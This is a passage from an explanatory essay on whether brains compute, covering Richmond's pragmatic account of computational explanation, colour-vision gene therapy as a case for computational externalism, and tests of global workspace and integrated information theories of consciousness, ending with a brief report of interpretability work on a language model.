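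An algorithm combines such functions into a sequence of steps from input to output. In Jeffress's model, the brain delays the signals, compares them, finds the most active detector and turns the head. Such a description covers what happens between the stimulus and the response, and it can have rivals. One rival proposal is that the brain has two large groups of cells, one on each side, instead of a separate detector for each direction. Each group becomes more active as the sound moves towards the opposite side. The brain then compares the groups. Equal activity indicates that the sound is straight ahead, and a large difference indicates that it is well to the side.

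Jeffress's model predicts cells whose preferred delays cover the range that the animal's head can produce. Recordings from barn owls fit this prediction fairly well. But in gerbils and guinea pigs, many cells prefer delays longer than the head can produce, which fits the rival model better.

Conceptual tools from computing also suggest questions about how many parts a mechanism needs and how precise it must be. To distinguish directions 5 degrees apart from far left to far right, Jeffress's model needs 37 types of detector, whereas the rival model needs only two groups of cells but has to compare them accurately. People can notice when a source straight ahead moves by about one degree, which changes the delay by only 0.01 milliseconds. Since a single spike lasts roughly a hundred times as long, an engineer might suspect that the brain averages over many noisy cells, and a neuroscientist could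 look for evidence of this. In a similar example from Richmond, neuroscientists look for recurrent connections in the brain partly because they know what such connections allow artificial networks to do.

He also discusses two kinds of hierarchy. In one, a system works out simple features of its input and uses them to identify more abstract ones. The brain might use arrival times to find a sound's direction, then use changes in direction to follow its path, and so recognise a passing bicycle. In the other, a few simple operations combine to produce more complex ones. For instance, a standard model of how insects see motion delays one signal and compares it with another, as in hearing, but the signals come from neighbouring points in the eye. Someone who has studied this operation in hearing knows what sort of circuit to look for in vision.

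None of this required deciding whether the brainstem is a computer. On Richmond's account, which he calls the Pragmatic Approach, a computational explanation succeeds if it accurately describes the causal structure that produces an ability and meets the standards and goals of cognitive science. He says that, as far as explanation is concerned, "there might as well be no such thing as a computer".

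### What ties a model to a brain

Richmond considers four objections to his own account. One is that the triviality problem returns in another form. He offers no definition of a computer for a rock to satisfy, but he also doesn't say what it takes for a computational model to be true of its target. Without such a condition, someone could claim that a model of addition is true of a rock.

He replies that every scientific model raises this question, and that the answer for models in general should also work for computational ones. Existing knowledge restricts the options further. If a neuroscientist said that her model of memory was correct merely because there was some mapping between it and the brain's wiring, she "would be laughed out of the lab meeting". She could propose that certain terms in the model correspond to the strengths of synapses, the connections between neurons. But this would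 be appropriate only if synaptic strengths had the right causal role in memory, which some scientists doubt.

This seems enough to deal with the rock, but perhaps not with the strange translations that Sutter and colleagues found for neural networks. (This doubt doesn't come from a published reply to Richmond.) A researcher can use existing knowledge to work out which neurons matter, but it may not help her decide how complicated a translation she can use. Richmond could agree with Geiger and colleagues that an explanation should also help us predict new cases. This suits his account well, since he already thinks good explanations depend partly on our goals.

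Another objection is that without a definition of a computer, we can't say which systems should receive computational explanations. Richmond accepts that his account doesn't rule any system out. Someone who finds the tools helpful for explaining the weather can use them without concluding that storms compute. But he expects them to be unhelpful in most cases. They should work best on systems that design or natural selection has shaped to produce appropriate outputs efficiently, because people developed the tools for systems like that. If Chemero is right about what cognitive scientists should study, the tools will be much less useful for studying minds too. This would undermine computationalism without showing that the brain isn't a computer.

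The boundary of computational explanation is also unclear. A model that treats evolution as an optimising algorithm borrows less from computer science than a typical model of vision does, and Richmond accepts it as a less typical computational explanation. The explanation of sound localisation is also mixed, since the formula for the delay is ordinary physics, while the wiring diagram and the questions about resource use come from computing. Richmond can accept this vagueness because he thinks an explanation never gets its force from being classed as computational.

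Someone could accept the Pragmatic Approach and add that anything with a successful computational explanation is thereby a computer. Richmond calls this addition a metaphysical appendix, and thinks it does no harm if its supporters agree that it plays no role in understanding the explanations. But because the success of an explanation depends partly on our goals and knowledge, the appendix implies that whether something is a computer also depends partly on our goals and knowledge. Coelho Mollo and others reject views with this implication, and Richmond worries that arguing about it would distract people from what his account gets right.

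Rescorla's *A Theory of Computational Implementation* (2016) may offer a safer addition to Richmond's account. It defends the view that a system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it. More precisely, the system must reliably move between computational states as the model's instructions require. Whether it does so doesn't seem to depend on what anyone wants to explain. Since Richmond already requires accuracy, he could probably accept this definition without making what counts as a computer depend on our goals. He could still say that we don't need the definition to understand computational explanations, because they already relied on the model's accuracy.

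### Why the tools work on brains

Another objection, also not taken from a published reply to Richmond, is that the tools' success needs explaining. Fluid dynamics is useful for studying traffic because traffic resembles a fluid in certain ways. Cars don't vanish between junctions, so they build up behind a bottleneck as water does behind an obstruction, and they slow down where the road is crowded. If tools designed for computers work so well on brains, perhaps brains and computers have something in common too, and perhaps that is what we should mean by "computing".

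The traffic example also suggests a good reply. We can say exactly how traffic resembles a fluid without saying what a fluid is. Similarly, if Jeffress's model works for the barn owl, it works because the owl has fibres that delay signals and cells that detect when signals coincide. Other computational explanations may work because of quite different facts. Richmond mentions one general fact, that design or selection has shaped some systems to produce appropriate outputs efficiently, but this is also true of kidneys, so it wouldn't be a good definition of computing. The tools' success does seem to depend on facts about the brain, but these facts needn't amount to a single property that all computers share.

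This reply makes it harder to distinguish a brain from a burning forest. Scientists sometimes model a forest fire as a grid of cells, each unburnt, burning or burnt, where an unburnt cell catches fire if a neighbouring cell is burning. The formalism comes from computer science, and the model describes a causal process. So on Richmond's account, the model appears to be a computational explanation of the fire, though perhaps not a very typical one. On Piccinini's account, the forest does not compute, because the fire has no function.

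Anderson and Piccinini raise a related objection in their reply to *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, by the philosopher André Curtis-Trudel. They say that any physical system has many computational models, and that having such a model doesn't show that the system computes or that a computation explains what it does. They think philosophers have made progress by learning to separate computational modelling from computational explanation.

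Richmond separates them too, because he thinks computational explanations must be process models. But the forest model is also a process model, so he would have to say that the brain and the forest differ in how much the tools help us understand them. Some scientists seem to want no more than this. Richmond cites the neuroscientists Daniel Yamins and James DiCarlo, who describe their models as a way of formalising knowledge about how the brain is connected. Anyone who thinks that brains compute in a way that forests don't will find his account incomplete, but they will need to show what that claim adds to the explanation.

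### How far from Chalmers and the mechanists?

Richmond thinks that good computational explanations describe causal structure, which makes his account closer to its rivals than it first appears. (This comparison, too, does not come from a published critic.) If Jeffress's model accurately describes an owl's brainstem, then separate parts of the brainstem correspond to the model's fibres and detectors, and they reliably affect one another as the model specifies. This comes close to satisfying both Chalmers's definition of implementing a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) and Kaplan and Craver's test for models in neuroscience.

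These philosophers may therefore agree about the owl but disagree about what we have to understand first. Chalmers thinks computation can't be a foundation for cognitive science until we know what implementation is. Richmond thinks a computational model has to be accurate in the same way as any other model, so we don't need a special theory of what makes it accurate. Piccinini also requires the mechanism to have a function and to process medium-independent vehicles. On the Pragmatic Approach, facts about design or selection may help us predict where the tools will work, but an explanation can succeed without those facts.

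Richmond avoids less of the old debate than he suggests. He still needs an account of when a model accurately describes a causal structure, even though he doesn't need to define computing, and he leaves that account to the general theory of models. Chalmers's definition and the causal abstraction of Geiger and colleagues are serious attempts at one. He could use either as a theory of accuracy without treating it as a theory of what computers are.

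Some computational explanations may not simply describe causes. Richmond says that he isn't trying to account for explanations of why a system is the way it is, such as Chirimuuta's. In *Limitative computational explanations* (2023), Curtis-Trudel argues against accounts that treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. For example, if no algorithm can find the shortest route through a large number of towns in a reasonable time, this could help explain why people settle for a fairly short route, whatever the causal structure of their brains. Results about what algorithms can't do are also tools from computer science, so the Pragmatic Approach could probably include such explanations, but only if it allowed that computational explanations sometimes do more than describe causes.

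### When the owl misses

Like Piccinini, Tucker thinks that a theory of computation should make sense of miscomputation. In *Miscomputing Individualistically*, he compares this with the requirement that a theory of representation explain misrepresentation. He complains that philosophers, including Piccinini, have confused miscomputation with any malfunction of a computing mechanism. *How to Explain Miscomputation* describes miscomputation as a special kind of malfunction. Neither work is aimed at Richmond, who could say that the requirement doesn't apply to him because he has no theory of computation. But scientists distinguish between correct and incorrect performance, so it would be a problem if he couldn't make sense of that distinction.

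Suppose a disease slows the fibres from an owl's left ear, delaying the signal by 0.13 milliseconds. A mouse rustles 30 degrees to the right. The sound reaches the left ear 0.29 milliseconds after the right ear, as usual, but the left ear's signal reaches the detectors 0.42 milliseconds late. The detector for 45 degrees responds most strongly, and the owl strikes 15 degrees too far to the right. Now suppose a healthy owl hears only the mouse's echo from a wall and strikes at the wall. Both owls miss, but only the sick one seems to have computed wrongly, because the healthy one followed the right procedure on misleading input.

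Richmond can distinguish the two cases, because Jeffress's model correctly describes what happened in the healthy owl but not in the sick one. His parallel paper, *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, suggests what he might say about the mismatch. It discusses the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that seems to respond selectively to faces. We can model this area as sorting faces from other things, but the model isn't perfectly accurate, since people sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. Richmond thinks modellers idealise, which means they deliberately ignore some cases to make a model simpler and more useful. They mainly want to explain why people recognise faces so well, so they can set many failures aside as misrepresentations. He compares this to mineralogists, who call a crystal imperfect if it doesn't fit their prototype.

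Modellers can also study failures that reveal something about the system. For example, seeing faces in objects is a systematic error that a good model of face perception may need to capture. Similarly, if the sick owl's errors always corresponded to 0.13 milliseconds, they would be good evidence that its brain uses timing to locate sounds.

Applying this account to computation, we can say that the sick owl miscomputed because its brain departed from the process that normally enables owls to find mice. But the error then depends on our choosing to explain that ability, much as miscomputation depends on perspective in Dewhurst's version of the mechanistic view. Piccinini can say that the brainstem failed to perform its function regardless of what anyone was studying. The pragmatic account seems to explain why scientists talk about errors, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the owl's brain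 would have made an error even if nobody had wanted to explain it.

### Other deflationists

Deflationists about computation think that computational explanations commit us to less about the brain than philosophers usually suppose. Richmond's closest ally is probably Curtis-Trudel, who argues in *Computation in Context* (2024) that computational descriptions can be informative even if every sufficiently complex system implements every computation. He borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which a pile of playing cards contains fifty-two cards but only one deck. This doesn't make counting trivial, because context determines what we are counting. Similarly, he thinks that a system implements a computation only relative to a "labelling scheme", a way of regarding its physical states as computational ones.

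His example of a laptop shows why this matters. The number of steps needed to sort n numbers is roughly proportional to n² for the selection sort algorithm and to n log n for mergesort. For 1,000 numbers, that is about a million steps versus about ten thousand. We might explain why a laptop is slow by saying that it uses selection sort, but this explanation would fail if the laptop also implemented mergesort. Curtis-Trudel can reply that, relative to the labelling scheme that matters in this context, the laptop implements only selection sort.

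Anderson and Piccinini object that the analogy with cards doesn't apply to the rock. Once we choose how to divide a pile into parts, the number of parts is objective, but the mappings used for the rock capture nothing about its physical structure. Richmond can agree, since a model with such a mapping would be useless to science. Curtis-Trudel avoids the problem by making implementation relative to context, whereas Richmond tries to explain the models' success without implementation. Egan probably wouldn't follow either of them, since she defends the view in the title of her paper *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*. Shagrir has noted that accounts like Curtis-Trudel's, which appeal to an explanatory perspective, don't seem realist enough for Egan.

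Amin's dissertation, *Deflating Physical Computation*, argues that computational models explain by capturing "difference-makers", without requiring the brain to literally compute. For example, the speed of a fibre in the owl's brain affects where the owl strikes, but the exact proteins in the fibre's membrane may not matter as long as the speed stays the same. This is a more direct explanation of the models' success than Richmond's list of borrowed tools. The two accounts seem compatible, because the tools could be a good way to find the difference-makers.

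Danielle Williams, by contrast, thinks we still need a theory of implementation. Part of her criticism of the mechanistic account was that we can't get from a mechanism to a formal computation just by leaving out details. The same problem may arise for functional abstraction, because an engineer who calls a strong current "1" ignores the wire's other properties and also relates the wire to a number. Richmond could reply that physicists do something similar when they describe a planet's orbit as an ellipse. If so, Williams's question is about how mathematics applies to the world, and it arises for much of science as well as for computational explanations.

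### Representation without a definition

Richmond takes the same approach to neural representation. He argues that when scientists say part of the brain represents something, they are often using the structure of the environment to model the brain. He illustrates this with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose gears tracked the sun and moon. Researchers understand one part, a pin that moves in a slot, by describing it in terms of an irregularity in the moon's motion. The astronomy helps them model the gears whether or not the part really represents the moon.

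The owl's case is similar. In the world, a sound's direction is related to the delay between its arrival at one ear and the other. If the owl's brain reliably goes from a state that corresponds to a delay of 0.29 milliseconds to one that corresponds to a direction of 30 degrees, that relation is also a rough model of what the brain does. Richmond sums this up as "the environment models the brain". The model only describes the relation between input and output, so we still need something like Jeffress's delays and detectors to explain the steps in between.

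Richmond calls his approach methodological nominalism. He thinks we can understand how explanations that mention representations work without knowing what the property of being a representation is, though he doesn't deny that there is one. He compares this to ecology. Biologists have trouble saying what all trees or all fish have in common, but an ecologist can still be right that a river has fewer fish because there are fewer trees nearby. Richmond therefore considers himself a realist about the brain's causal structure and about the truth of good explanations. Unlike Egan, who treats content as a gloss outside the scientific theory, Richmond gives representational ideas a role in developing the models.

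The approach also helps Richmond respond to a dilemma critics have raised for deflationists about representation. If being a representation is trivial, deflationism seems no different from the view that there are no representations in the brain. If it isn't trivial, a traditional theory could presumably define it. Richmond replies that he hasn't given an account of what representations are, so he has neither trivialised them nor supplied a definition that a traditional theory could adopt. He could say the same about computers.

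If these ideas are useful because of what they help scientists do, researchers should be able to test whether they help. Richmond suggests using methods from the psychology of explanation, where researchers study the predictions and generalisations people make after hearing different kinds of explanation. For instance, they could give some students a wiring diagram of the owl's brainstem and others only a list of its cells and their properties, then ask both groups what would happen if a fibre slowed down. Richmond's own case relies heavily on examples of successful science, which show that computational tools are useful but not how much better they are than the alternatives.

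The method is also limited because it lets someone set implementation aside when asking how explanations work, but not when claiming that implementing a computation is enough for having a mind. Richmond has since argued, in *Computational Externalism* (2024), that the brain has computational structure only in relation to its environment. This sounds like the kind of metaphysical claim he wanted to avoid, though he could perhaps read it as a claim about which of the brain's causes and effects belong in a good explanation.

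## Whether the environment helps fix what a brain computes

In *Computational Externalism*, Richmond says he thinks a brain's environment helps determine its computational structure, by which he means the part of its causal structure that belongs in a diagram of what it computes. Such a diagram leaves out most of the causal detail in a brain.

This is structural externalism, the view that the environment affects which steps there are in a computation. Most earlier externalists claimed instead that the environment affects how we should classify a given series of steps, for instance as a computation about edges or about shadows. Richmond counts only four earlier defenders of structural externalism, including Shagrir, and says that all of them argued from what brain states represent or what they are for. He relies on neither, and he uses colour vision as his example because he wants a case from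 real science instead of an invented gate.

### What a third kind of cone adds

Human retinas normally contain three types of cone cell, called S, M and L because they respond best to short, medium and long wavelengths of light. Each type has its own light-absorbing pigment. A single cone can't distinguish colour from brightness, because a dim light that it absorbs well can excite it as much as a bright light that it absorbs badly. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

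| Light | M response | L response | L − M |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| red, equally intense | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| red, four times as intense | 80 | 240 | 160 |

S cones barely respond to any of these lights. An animal with only S and M cones therefore can't tell the green light from the intense red one, but an animal that also has L cones can do so by subtraction. Vision scientists write the general form of this computation as

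aL(λ) − bM(λ)

where λ is the mix of wavelengths in the light, L(λ) and M(λ) are the responses of the two cone types, and a and b are weights. They call it an opponent computation because the two responses count in opposite directions. A green light sixteen times as intense would also give a difference of 160, so the brain needs other comparisons too. Early vision also appears to compute L + M and S − (L + M).

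An animal is a trichromat if it needs a mixture of three fixed lights to match every colour it can see, and a dichromat if two are enough. Most mammals are dichromats, and so were the ancestors of today's monkeys and apes. In the Old World branch, which includes humans, a duplicated pigment gene on the X chromosome later mutated and produced a third type of cone. Most New World monkeys have only one such gene on each X chromosome, but the gene comes in several versions. Males are therefore dichromats, while a female who inherits two different versions is a trichromat, because each of her cones uses only one of her X chromosomes.

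Richmond's argument depends on the hypothesis that the first animals with a third cone type immediately gained a new dimension of colour vision, without any relevant change to the circuits behind the cones. Two teams have tried to repeat this step in the laboratory.

### New pigments for mice and monkeys

Gerald Jacobs, Jeremy Nathans and their colleagues studied female mice that had a human L pigment gene on one X chromosome and the mouse's own M gene on the other. According to UCSB's *Genetic Modification Enables Mice to See New Colors* (2007), they selected mice with roughly equal numbers of M and L cones and ran tens of thousands of trials. In each trial, a mouse saw three lit panels and earned a drop of soya milk by picking the one that differed. The altered mice chose correctly 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary mice were right a third of the time, no better than chance.

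A few critics doubt that these mice gained a new dimension of colour vision. Richmond cites Makous, and later Cornelissen and Brenner, who think the mice may only have become sensitive to differences in texture and illumination. For example, a plain red panel might look grainy because it would excite each L cone more than the M cones beside it. Mice are also awkward subjects because, as *Colour opponency is widespread across the mouse subcortical visual system* explains, many cones in ordinary mice contain both S and M pigment. The altered mice also grew up with the third pigment, so their brains had time to adapt to it.

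The experiment on monkeys avoids this last problem. Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009), in *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, reported on two adult squirrel monkeys that had been dichromats since birth. The monkeys had learned to find a patch of coloured dots among grey ones and touch it for juice. The dots varied in size and brightness, so the monkeys couldn't use brightness to find the patch. Before treatment, the team tested each monkey three times on sixteen hues, which took more than a year. Neither monkey could tell a certain blue-green or a certain red-violet from grey, and practice didn't help.

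The team then injected a virus carrying a human L pigment gene behind each retina. An estimated 15 to 36 per cent of the M cones began to make L pigment as well as their own, and so responded more to long wavelengths. About 20 weeks after the injections, both monkeys began to see the blue-green and red-violet patches. They needed stronger colours than a trichromatic female did. Their saturation threshold averaged 0.08, while hers was below 0.03. The improvement lasted more than two years.

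Greater sensitivity to red doesn't explain the result. If the new pigment had done nothing else, the monkeys would still have been dichromats, and a slightly different blue-green would have looked grey to them. Mancuso and colleagues tested other hues across the range where this could happen, and the monkeys could distinguish all of them from grey. The injections alone don't explain the result either. Three monkeys had earlier received a faulty version of the virus, which produced no measurable change in their cones. The team tested the colour vision of one of them, and it had not improved a year later.

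### Did the circuits stay the same?

Richmond argues that the circuits behind the cones stayed the same while the correct computational description of them changed, and that no difference inside the animal plausibly accounts for the new description. He concludes that something outside the animal must help to account for it.

Much of the evidence for the first premise is about timing. In a monkey that received the L gene together with a gene for a fluorescent marker, the team saw a faint glow after 9 weeks that grew stronger until week 24. At 16 weeks they still couldn't detect any response from the L pigment. The treated monkeys' new vision thus appeared at about the time there was enough pigment to support it, and Mancuso and colleagues concluded that no rewiring had occurred. But the pigment built up over many weeks, and the circuits could have adjusted gradually as it did. The review *Plasticity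 in perception* calls it uncertain how far the monkeys' brains used existing pathways and how far they recalibrated. Jacobs, who didn't take part in the monkey study, told The Scientist that it was more evidence that the visual system is "incredibly plastic".

Richmond replies that if plasticity explained the new vision, it should also work for more than three types of cone. Many women have four or five types, but the evidence that any of them see a fourth dimension of colour is disputed. This gives the reply some support, though a woman's fourth pigment often differs only slightly from one of the others, so it may give her brain little extra information about colour.

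A better reason to accept the premise is that we can see how an unchanged circuit could do the job. Some ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the retina, are excited by a single cone at the centre of a small patch and inhibited by the cones around it. Suppose a cell subtracts the average response of six surrounding cones from the response of the centre cone. If all seven are M cones, the cell gives 80 − 80 = 0 for both the green light and the intense red light in the table. It responds only when the centre and the surround receive different amounts of light, as they might at the edge of an object.

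If the centre cone and three of the others are changed into L cones, the cell gives 90 − 85 = 5 for the green light and 240 − 160 = 80 for the intense red light. In general it computes L − (L + M)/2 = ½L − ½M, so it now performs the opponent computation, with both weights equal to a half, even though its wiring hasn't changed. Chang and colleagues, whom Richmond cites, suggest that red-green vision began in roughly this way, in cells that had previously helped with the perception of shape.

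### The same subtraction all along

According to Chang and colleagues, these cells used to compare centre with surround and now compare L with M. Other vision scientists think the relevant cells already served colour vision. They propose that a system comparing M with S split in two when L cones appeared, with some cells now computing M − (S + L) and others L − (S + M). The two groups disagree about what the cells computed before and after, but both describe a change in the computation without a relevant change in the wiring.

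One could object that the dichromat's cells were computing L − M all along, but were subtracting M from M because there were no L cones. Richmond answers that he knows of no work on dichromats that describes the cells this way, and that philosophers shouldn't impose such a description on the science.

The objection is harder to answer if we describe the operation as subtracting the surround from the centre. My imaginary ganglion cell did that throughout, and only its inputs changed. A calculator doesn't start to compute a different function when someone types in different numbers. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, relies on this idea to defend her view that a device computes the same mathematical function wherever it is.

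Richmond introduces his argument with a toy example that has the same difficulty. In a simple visual system, detector A responds to violet light and excites an output cell, while detector B responds to infrared and inhibits it. The cell fires if its total input is above zero. At first the cornea blocks all infrared, so B is never active, and Richmond suggests that the cell computes f(A), where f is the threshold rule. Then the animal evolves a cornea that lets infrared through, and the cell now computes f(A/2 − B), although nothing behind the cornea has changed. But the second formula was already true of the first system, because when B is 0, A/2 is above zero exactly when A is. An internalist, someone who thinks computational structure depends only on what is inside the system, can say that the cell computed f(A/2 − B) from the start and that f(A) was a convenient shortcut.

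Richmond could reply that this includes too much. The cell would also respond to an electrode or a dose of poison. If we include everything it would do under any influence, its computational structure grows to contain its whole causal structure, and the computational description no longer leaves anything out. An internalist who includes infrared but excludes poison has to explain why, and the natural explanation is that only some influences matter to how the animal uses light. I think this is the best argument for externalism, and it doesn't depend on the details of colour vision. However, it doesn't show that the ganglion cell's computation changed, because "centre minus surround" already leaves out poison and electrodes.

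### Looking for the difference inside

The treatment changed the monkeys' eyes but not their surroundings, so the experiment can't show directly that the environment matters. At most it shows that what one part of an animal computes depends on another part. Richmond needs his third premise to draw a conclusion about the environment.

The obvious internal difference is the new type of cone. Richmond points out that a new cone might not change the computation, since its pigment could have almost the same sensitivity as an existing one, or it could feed only into a circuit that keeps track of day and night. The internalist could require a third type of cone with a distinct sensitivity, connected to the colour circuits in the usual way. Richmond replies that the women with four or five cone types meet a similar condition but seem to perform the same computations as everyone else. He also rejects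 an appeal to patterns of neural activity, because these change whenever someone closes their eyes, and nobody thinks that the brain's computational structure changes too.

An internalist might answer that an extra cone type counts only if the difference it makes is large enough to stand out from the random variation in the circuit's own signals. This standard refers to nothing outside the head, and it could explain why a fourth pigment often adds nothing. But the internalist also has to say which circuits are for colour vision. Colour vision is usually defined as the ability to tell mixtures of wavelengths apart whatever their intensity, and that definition refers to light, which is outside the head. Richmond admits that an internalist might still find a suitable difference, so his case is a fairly good challenge to internalists but doesn't prove them wrong.

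### This environment or every environment

An account of computation might have to mention the environment without implying that moving a brain would change what it computes. Richmond distinguishes narrow externalism, the view that a system's current environment helps determine its computational structure, from broad externalism. According to broad externalism, all the environments the system might occupy, or at least those of interest to cognitive science, help determine that structure, and the current one has no special weight.

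On the broad view, computation is like fragility. We can't say what it is for a glass to be fragile without mentioning things outside the glass, such as hard floors. But two identical glasses are equally fragile, even if one is in a kitchen and the other is wrapped in a blanket, because fragility depends on what would happen if they hit a hard floor. Similarly, on broad externalism, every brain is assessed against the same list of environments. Two brains with the same internal structure would respond in the same ways across the whole list, so they have the same computational structure wherever they are. On the narrow view, identical brains in different places could compute different things, which would matter a great deal if computation sufficed for consciousness.

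Richmond thinks the broad view is more plausible, because neuroscientists want a single theory that predicts how neurons respond to any stimulus and don't want to invent a new computational structure each time an animal goes somewhere else. He still counts the view as externalist, because its account of what determines the computation refers to the environment. Many philosophers would call it internalist, since it allows no computational difference without an internal one. Richmond rejects their definition partly because it wouldn't help scientists, who could compare a brain's computations in two environments only if they already knew how to find out what it was computing in each.

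His definition is reasonable for that purpose, but it makes his thesis weaker than it sounds. Most people would say that a glass is fragile in itself, and by the same reasoning a broad externalist could say that a brain has its computational structure in itself.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Some neuroscientists hope to build a connectome, a map of every neuron and connection in a brain. Richmond argues that the brain's computational structure "just ain't in the connectome", even if the map is perfect. He thinks this explains why researchers still understand so little of the behaviour of the worm *C. elegans*, although they have had a detailed map of its nervous system for years. The worm is weak evidence for his claim because, as he notes, connectomes also tend to omit how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits, and these gaps might be enough to explain the difficulty.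 He draws the same conclusion about artificial neural networks, where researchers who know every connection strength would still have to study the data a network learns from and works on.

One can accept much of this advice without being an externalist. Even Egan agrees that theorists must study an organism's surroundings to find out which problems its brain needs to solve. And if broad externalism is right, a map that included the strength and effect of every connection would settle what the brain computes, but nobody could work out what that is without knowing which lights, sounds and tasks to consider.

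## Whether computation explains conscious experience

Someone who knew everything a person's brain computes would understand a great deal about what that person can do. It is less clear that they would understand what it is like to be that person, partly because people who ask for an explanation of consciousness want different things explained. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, introduces phenomenal consciousness through examples, such as the sting people notice when they pinch the backs of their hands. A person who feels this sting can say where it hurts, tell it apart from a tickle and decide to stop pinching. We can look for the computations behind these abilities as we would for hearing or memory. People might also want an explanation of the experience's structure, such as why the sting feels more like a burn than like a tune, or of the fact that it feels like anything at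 all.

### Getting into the workspace

The best-known computational explanation of the abilities is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop a version called global neuronal workspace theory, which they summarise in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

On this theory, specialised modules do most of the brain's processing, in parallel and unconsciously. One recognises faces, another analyses sentences and another keeps the body upright, and they mostly can't use one another's results. The brain also has a workspace that can hold very little information. Modules compete to put information into it, and the workspace amplifies the winning information and broadcasts it to all the modules.

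Suppose a woman passes a friend in a crowd. Her face module may identify him, but she can't say his name while the result stays inside that module. If the result wins the competition, her speech system can produce his name, her memory can retrieve the fact that he borrowed a book, and her motor system can prepare a wave. Dehaene and Naccache add that a conscious system must also monitor itself, for instance to detect its errors and to know what it doesn't know.

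Global workspace theorists think that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, in an event they call ignition. In an invented example, a circuit doubles any signal above 10 on each cycle, up to a limit of 80, and halves any signal below 10. If the signal for one face starts at 11 and the signal for another starts at 9, the first rises to 22, 44 and then 80, while the second falls to 4.5 and then 2.25. The workspace broadcasts only the first face, even though the two signals were almost equally strong at the start.

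The theory therefore predicts a sudden, widespread and lasting burst of brain activity when someone becomes aware of a stimulus. Without awareness, the activity should stay local and die away. When researchers repeatedly show people a barely visible stimulus, they should find two distinct kinds of response with few in between. Dehaene and Naccache cite evidence for these predictions and put the start of the burst at about a quarter of a second after the stimulus. The workspace's limited capacity also explains why people concentrating on one thing can miss a person in a gorilla suit.

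Daniel Dennett preferred to say that information can have more or less "fame in the brain", influencing some processes but not others. Schwitzgebel describes visual illusions that support this view. People say that one of two equal objects looks smaller, but they open their fingers to the same width when they reach for each. A defender of all-or-nothing ignition can reply that modules sometimes share information without using the workspace.

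The workspace may also contain states that aren't conscious, and some conscious states may lie outside it. A speaker's wish to impress her colleagues may affect everything she does during a talk without entering her experience. People may feel their shoes all day, though they rarely report it or act on it. The feeling seems to be there whenever they check, but checking may produce it, as opening a refrigerator turns on the light. If people do have such unattended experiences, the theory could be right about what enables them to report and reason but wrong about which states are conscious.

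### Testing two theories on the same brains

One of the workspace theory's best-known rivals is integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi developed with colleagues. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as an integrated whole. IIT's supporters expect human consciousness to depend mainly on the back of the cortex, whereas workspace theorists emphasise the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

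Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested both theories in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of the two theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed data from 256 people: 120 in brain scanners that track blood flow, 102 with sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

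Participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The images faced left, right or forwards. In some blocks, participants looked out for a particular face and a particular object, so the letters were irrelevant. In others, they looked out for a letter and a letter-like shape, so the faces and objects were irrelevant. This helped the researchers separate the effects of seeing an image from those of using it in the task.

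| | Workspace prediction | IIT prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what a person sees | The prefrontal cortex holds it | The back of the cortex holds it, and prefrontal activity adds nothing | Both regions distinguished faces from objects, but clear evidence about which way a face pointed came only from the back |
| How the experience lasts | Short prefrontal bursts when the image appears and when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the image is visible | Prefrontal bursts only when the image appeared; some lasting activity at the back |
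| Which areas work together | Face and object areas briefly synchronise with the prefrontal cortex | Face and object areas stay synchronised with early visual areas | The agreed measure supported neither; a different measure found brief links of both kinds |

To find out what information each region held, the researchers trained a program to identify what a participant was seeing from brain activity, using images irrelevant to the task, and then tested it on relevant ones. With electrode data, the program told faces from objects more than 95 per cent of the time at the back of the cortex and about 70 per cent of the time in the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But it could not tell which way a face was pointing from the prefrontal electrodes. With magnetic data from the prefrontal cortex, it was right only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance,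 and some of that signal may have leaked from the back of the cortex.

The missing prefrontal bursts are a more serious problem for the workspace theory. When a face disappears and leaves a blank screen, the viewer's experience changes, so the workspace should update. Yet none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern of activity both when the face appeared and when it disappeared. The method could detect this pattern, because it did so at ten electrodes in visual areas. For IIT, the main problem was the lack of lasting synchrony, although only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

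A reply defending the workspace theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, points out that the prefrontal cortex did respond when images appeared, even when they were irrelevant to the task. It adds that participants could see every image clearly, so the study couldn't test the theory's central claims about how conscious and unconscious processing differ. This does limit what the experiment shows, but it doesn't explain why the prefrontal cortex didn't respond when the images disappeared.

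The results bear less on whether a workspace computation explains the abilities. Ferrante and colleagues say they tested where and how brains were supposed to implement each theory because the computational or mathematical core is difficult to test directly. A workspace theorist could therefore move the workspace out of the prefrontal cortex and keep the same account of competition and broadcast. In SciTechDaily's *Epic Brain Showdown Reveals Surprising Origins of Human Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says the theories differ too much in their assumptions and in what they are meant to explain for one experiment to decide between them.

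Researchers can examine the computation more directly in an artificial network. Dehaene and Naccache discuss work at the AI company Anthropic on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wes Gurnee, Jack Lindsey and their colleagues looked for patterns of internal activity that the model was ready to put into words. While the model was processing a Spanish passage, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but it continued the passage in Spanish. The same information was therefore available to several flexible tasks, while the automatic task of continuing the passage ran without it, much as the theory describes. This is some evidence that a workspace can support such abilities, but not that human brains have one, and it leaves open whether the model experiences anything.

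### Why nothing looks reddish green

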